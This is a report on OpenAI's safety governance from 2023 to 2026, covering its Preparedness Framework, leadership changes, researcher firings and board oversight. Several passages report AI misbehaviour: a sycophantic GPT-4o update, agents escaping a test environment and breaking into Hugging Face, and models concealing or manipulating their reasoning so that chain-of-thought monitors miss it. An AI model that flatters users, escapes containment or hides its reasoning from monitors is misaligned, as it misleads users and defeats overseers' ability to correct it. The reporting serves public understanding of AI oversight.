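The framework ties what OpenAI may do with a model to the model's test results. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a low rating meant the model was no more useful than textbooks and search engines. A medium rating meant it could help existing experts make a known weapon, and a high rating meant it could help anyone with basic training do so. OpenAI admitted that the levels were "speculative".

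Staff rated each model twice. They first tested it at its most dangerous, including versions they had specially trained for misuse, and then tested it again with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A high rating on the first test required tighter security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and using it without safeguards.

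The Preparedness team reported monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Management appointed the group's members and could decide without it, and the Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Mądry's team could therefore show that a model was dangerous, but neither the team nor the advisory group could stop a release.

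The process came under commercial pressure almost immediately. Sources cited by Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024.

### The April 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, kept the same chain of decision but changed much of the rest. It tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories passed, each with two thresholds:

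| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
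| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or keeps AI progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

A model goes through four steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses requests, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
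2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, what would prevent each one and how well that protection works.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. Management decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule it.

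A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, although the framework requires only stronger security for self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when its previous limit was medium. That makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the old rules also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its second rating down to medium. In the new version, OpenAI drops that second rating and calls the method "flawed". It has good reason to, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a test may comply once someone finds a way round the refusals. But the decision now depends on the committee's judgment instead of a fixed pass mark.

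The most disputed change was the removal of persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria and that it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by monitoring for propaganda campaigns. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called this a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the decision reasonable, since persuasion is vague and hard to test before release. OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies, covers "harmful manipulation", though the company still prefers monitoring to tests before release.

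Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed out that the update no longer required tests on specially trained versions of a model. The two texts confirm this. In the original, OpenAI promised such tests for each type of misuse, while the update mentions this kind of training only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

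Another new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit when OpenAI can use the clause, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

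The framework's weakest part was the Critical level. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. The framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but OpenAI did not do so. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that its new model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was still promising a revision. By then, some Astra training met the company's new security rules, but many other jobs remained on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first of its kind.

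### Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Sandhini Agarwal and the Safety Advisory Group

In July 2024, before his framework was revised, OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. Rogelberg describes safety as a related part of the new job. The newsletter Obsolete notes that the move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns. The timing is suggestive but does not prove why OpenAI moved him. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

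Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Quiñonero Candela helped prepare the 2025 framework but left the post before it came out. Obsolete learned this from his LinkedIn page in April 2025. He wrote that he had become "an intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier because years of management had taken him away from writing code. A company spokesperson said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

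OpenAI said it had reorganised and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. Members served one-year terms, which OpenAI said would combine experience with "fresh and timely perspectives". Several teams now shared the remaining preparedness work, including capability testing and safeguards.

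A committee can draw on more expertise than one manager, and spreading the work ties it more closely to how OpenAI builds its models. But the body OpenAI gave the work to can only advise, and the company did not name its other members. No single executive was now publicly responsible for catastrophic risk. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out which safety commitments the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible for them.

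OpenAI itself seems to have found the arrangement inadequate. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned that the job would be "stressful". Dylan Scandinaro was hired. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but the company disputes this.

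Agarwal left in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* gives no reason for her exit. The group continued after she left, and in October 2026 three dismissed safety researchers included it among the addressees of their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

### Miles Brundage and AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage worked on policy research at OpenAI for more than six years. His last team, AGI Readiness, studied how the company and the world should prepare for AGI. His remit shrank over time as OpenAI gave much of his earlier work, on safety testing methods and current AI policy, to newly hired executives with backgrounds in government and politics.

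Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024. In a post, he said that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish, and that outsiders often dismissed warnings from industry staff as hype. He thought he could do more good at a nonprofit. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economists under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Meyer speculates that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage did not say so.

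Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and that the rest of the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He said incentives across the industry lead companies to cut corners on everything from biased answers to catastrophic risk, and he wanted regulation to correct those incentives. He also favoured cooperation with China on safety, while Altman stressed competition.

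Brundage's departure was friendlier than Leike's. He still encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously, and Altman had commented on a draft of Brundage's post. The company said it was excited to follow his work and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to.

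### Joanne Jang and the Model Spec

The people who labelled data for InstructGPT needed instructions on what counts as a good answer. Joanne Jang's model behavior team turned such instructions into a public document, the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024. OpenAI meant it as a guide for the researchers and labellers who carry out RLHF, but it also gave outsiders a standard for judging the models.

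It contained broad objectives, firm rules such as not helping anyone make a chemical weapon, and defaults that developers and users could change. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules take priority over the developer's instructions, which take priority over the user's. Suppose a company builds a mathematics tutor and tells the model to give hints, not answers. If a pupil then tells the model to ignore that and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

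Despite written rules for good behaviour, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o led the model to flatter users and praise bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The agent in CoastRunners had failed in much the same way, by maximising its reward instead of doing what its designers intended.

In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Jang's team of about 14 people was joining a larger group, led by Max Schwarzer, that refines models after their initial training. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that work on model behaviour should be closer to core model development. Jang stayed at the company to start OAI Labs, a small group inventing ways to work with AI other than chat.

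The Model Spec has outlasted her team. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

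### Andrea Vallone and model policy

Andrea Vallone led Safety Systems' model policy team, which worked out how models should respond in sensitive or dangerous situations. In her last year at OpenAI, the hardest of these situations involved users in distress. Rogelberg reported that families had filed wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and that the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted that its safety features could "degrade" in long conversations.

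In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an estimated 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and said that a new version of its model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations.

Vallone left at the end of 2025, and her team reported to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she works under Leike. She said the move would let her continue her research, now on the behaviour of Anthropic's model, Claude.

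## Safety under the research organisation, 2024–2026

It is not publicly known who took over alignment research when Schulman left in August 2024. The next known head is Mia Glaese, who must have taken over between then and early 2026. Summify's *Mia Glaese*, a short profile online by March 2026, lists her as a vice president of research whose teams work on alignment, human data and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The profile is thin evidence, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, also reported that she was head of alignment before her promotion in July 2026.

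Her team's aims are close to Leike's. In *Researcher, Alignment*, a job advert still online in November 2026, OpenAI asks for alignment methods that improve as models become more capable, and for ways for people to supervise AI in very complex situations. New staff might measure how alignment changes with computing power, the length of a task or an attacker's resources. They might also train models to judge how likely their answers are to be right, or use AI to do alignment research.

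### Jakub Pachocki and *An Alien Mind*

Jakub Pachocki has been chief scientist since May 2024, when he succeeded Sutskever. He is not head of safety, but his view of where AI is going shapes the research that the safety teams have to keep up with. He set out that view in an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September 2026.

Pachocki wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three. He gave no date for full automation, but said OpenAI was directing its research towards it and passing up easier gains in mathematics to do so. The Superalignment team had also wanted an automated researcher, but for alignment, whereas Pachocki's would work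 on AI in general, including alignment.

He doubts that anyone can yet trust such a system. His main worry is generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training did not cover. He described two current ways of teaching good behaviour, each with a weakness:

- Developers can score a model's actions during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge, against a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training included.
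- They can also build on ideas of good conduct that the model picked up from its first training on text. If they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to bend those ideas until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

One case illustrated the first weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Pachocki noted that the agents had obeyed a limit against manipulating people but ignored others that their training should also have taught them.

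Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI relies heavily on checking its models' reasoning, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI rewards the result but tries not to reward or punish the working, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. A monitor that reads the working may then catch the plan. OpenAI hid the working from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

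Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely on this tool less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to combine the tool with monitors that read a network's internal activity, but expects confidence in monitoring to come to limit progress in general.

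He proposes turning voluntary company rules, such as the Preparedness Framework, into "widely mandated safety bars" that a developer must clear before going further. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hopes "voluntary slowdowns" will become common. He does not say what the bars should measure or how high they should be.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for slowdowns while steering the company towards self-improving AI, and the two positions are in obvious tension. He argues that a lab can influence events only from the frontier, and that it can stay there only by automating research. He also thinks strong models are needed to defend against other people's AI. Every leading lab could say the same, which is a good reason to set common rules but a weak reason to trust any single company to slow down. Still, he said plainly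 that no lab, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Joshua Achiam and the Mission Alignment team

On 25 September 2024 Altman announced a new Mission Alignment team under the researcher Joshua Achiam. Murati and two senior researchers resigned the same day. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It had seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026.

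OpenAI called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. The company described the change as routine and said the team's members had moved to similar work elsewhere, but did not say where. Achiam became "chief futurist", assigned to study how AI would change the world.

Several journalists mistook Mission Alignment, a small team that explained and promoted OpenAI's mission, for the team doing alignment research. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* suggested that it was the successor to Superalignment, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* stated this as fact. Another press report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, called its leader, Achiam, the former head of the "Alignment team" and quoted that team's job advert. But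 Schulman had taken over alignment research four months before Mission Alignment existed, and that research continued after Mission Alignment was disbanded. The research team was still advertising for staff nine months later.

Achiam told colleagues in early July 2026 that he was leaving, after nine years at the company and five months as chief futurist.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

That same week Johannes Heidecke told staff he was leaving too. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since Weng's departure in 2024. His work included training models to follow written safety rules and testing them for dangerous abilities. Zeff reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation meant to bring safety and research closer together, but gave no explanation from Heidecke.

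Under the new arrangement, all the safety teams report to Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under her. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them with much less time to prepare, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to WIRED, he said safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before release has missed the chance to change its behaviour during training, and can do little except delay it or add filters.

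The Next Web reported that critics think safety staff inside the research organisation have less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Chen's explanation gives this objection some support, because shorter release cycles leave less time for testing, and the executive who now oversees safety also oversees the research that produces the models. However, Safety Systems never had formal power to stop a release, and Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had made the change to release products faster.

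The Next Web also called Glaese's role "newly created", which is only partly right. She was already a vice president of research, and Weng had held the title of vice president of research and safety in 2024. The combination of jobs does seem new. Glaese oversaw alignment research before July and then took on safeguards and catastrophic-risk testing, so one executive now oversees three kinds of work that OpenAI had kept separate since 2023.

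OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 and had reported that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer after less than a year. Axios, citing WIRED, reported that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" when the break-in came to light.

### Dylan Scandinaro and the dispute over Preparedness

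Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 as head of Preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and said there was not much time to prevent it. He held the post for about five months.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Scandinaro's team at the end of July and divided its work, making separate senior staff responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

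OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget then corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

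Both versions describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, with no dedicated head of Preparedness above them. They differ on whether those specialists still form a team, and OpenAI has published nothing to settle this. The arrangement resembles the one OpenAI had in April 2025 and replaced within a year, when it advertised for a single head.

According to The Next Web, the case for dividing the work is that a central risk team can write warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists placed among the engineers may be able to fix what they find. The drawback is that nobody below Jain is responsible for all of this work, and she also runs the everyday safeguards. The assessments continued, as the August finding on Astra showed, but OpenAI has not said who made that finding.

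### Who holds each post

These are the last known holders as of December 2026. Most of the evidence dates from the summer and early autumn.

| Post | Holder | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Jakub Pachocki | His essay, 6 September |
| Chief research officer | Mark Chen | Zeff, 10 July |
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Zeff, 10 July |
| Head of alignment research | Mia Glaese; no separate successor known | Zeff, 10 July |
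| Head of Safety Systems | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | OpenAI's statement, 18 August |
| Head of Preparedness | Nobody known since Scandinaro; specialists report to Jain | OpenAI's statement, 18 August |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Not public; Sandhini Agarwal, the last known chair, has left | Axios, August |
| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation, September |

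In its August statement, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The appointment may have become permanent by then, or a spokesperson may just have shortened the title.

### The firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. All three worked on problems that Pachocki had called urgent, though none was a head of safety. Tomek Korbak studied why chain-of-thought monitoring worked less well on Astra models, and was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

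OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no details, but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. Balesni replied that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

In their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues described three rather different cases:

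- Korbak had dealt closely with METR. He said OpenAI had given the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while it went on.
- Balesni had discussed the proposed agreement with outsiders. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he had checked in with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
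- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that this didn't happen. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking material to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

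The main dispute is whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were, and the researchers say at least some did not yet exist. Neither side has published the policies or the messages, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang says her case concerned an email account, so it is not a clear example of punishment for contact with safety groups. But enforcing even a genuine confidentiality rule can frighten other staff out of useful conversations, which was the letter's main concern.

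The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI soon acted on the first request, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from within. The terms include a procedure for talking to employees, which partly meets the third request. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask for delays in publication.

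David Robinson, who had earlier led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

### The Safety and Security Committee

The three researchers addressed the board's Safety and Security Committee first, which has more formal power over safety than anyone described so far. The board created the committee in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team ended. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. At that stage the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to oversee his own decisions.

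That September, Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

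The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. One condition was that decisions about safety and security must put those concerns before money. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. He has no seat on the for-profit company's board, but under the California agreement he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives on AI safety. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

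Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that has criticised OpenAI, called Kolter a good choice but said the commitments might turn out to be "just the words on paper".

The committee is still not publicly known to have stopped a release, though OpenAI itself has held back work twice. OpenAI wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept one large Astra run on hold until 28 August. In late September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)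 attributed that decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The committee may have pressed for either step in private, but its proceedings are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it does.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a full member of the nonprofit Foundation's board but only a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

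Christiano had spent the intervening years at his own research centre and then in government, where he tested advanced models for national security risks. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but has agreed not to take part in its model evaluations or any of its work concerning OpenAI. This addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but also removes one of the government's most experienced specialists from its model testing.
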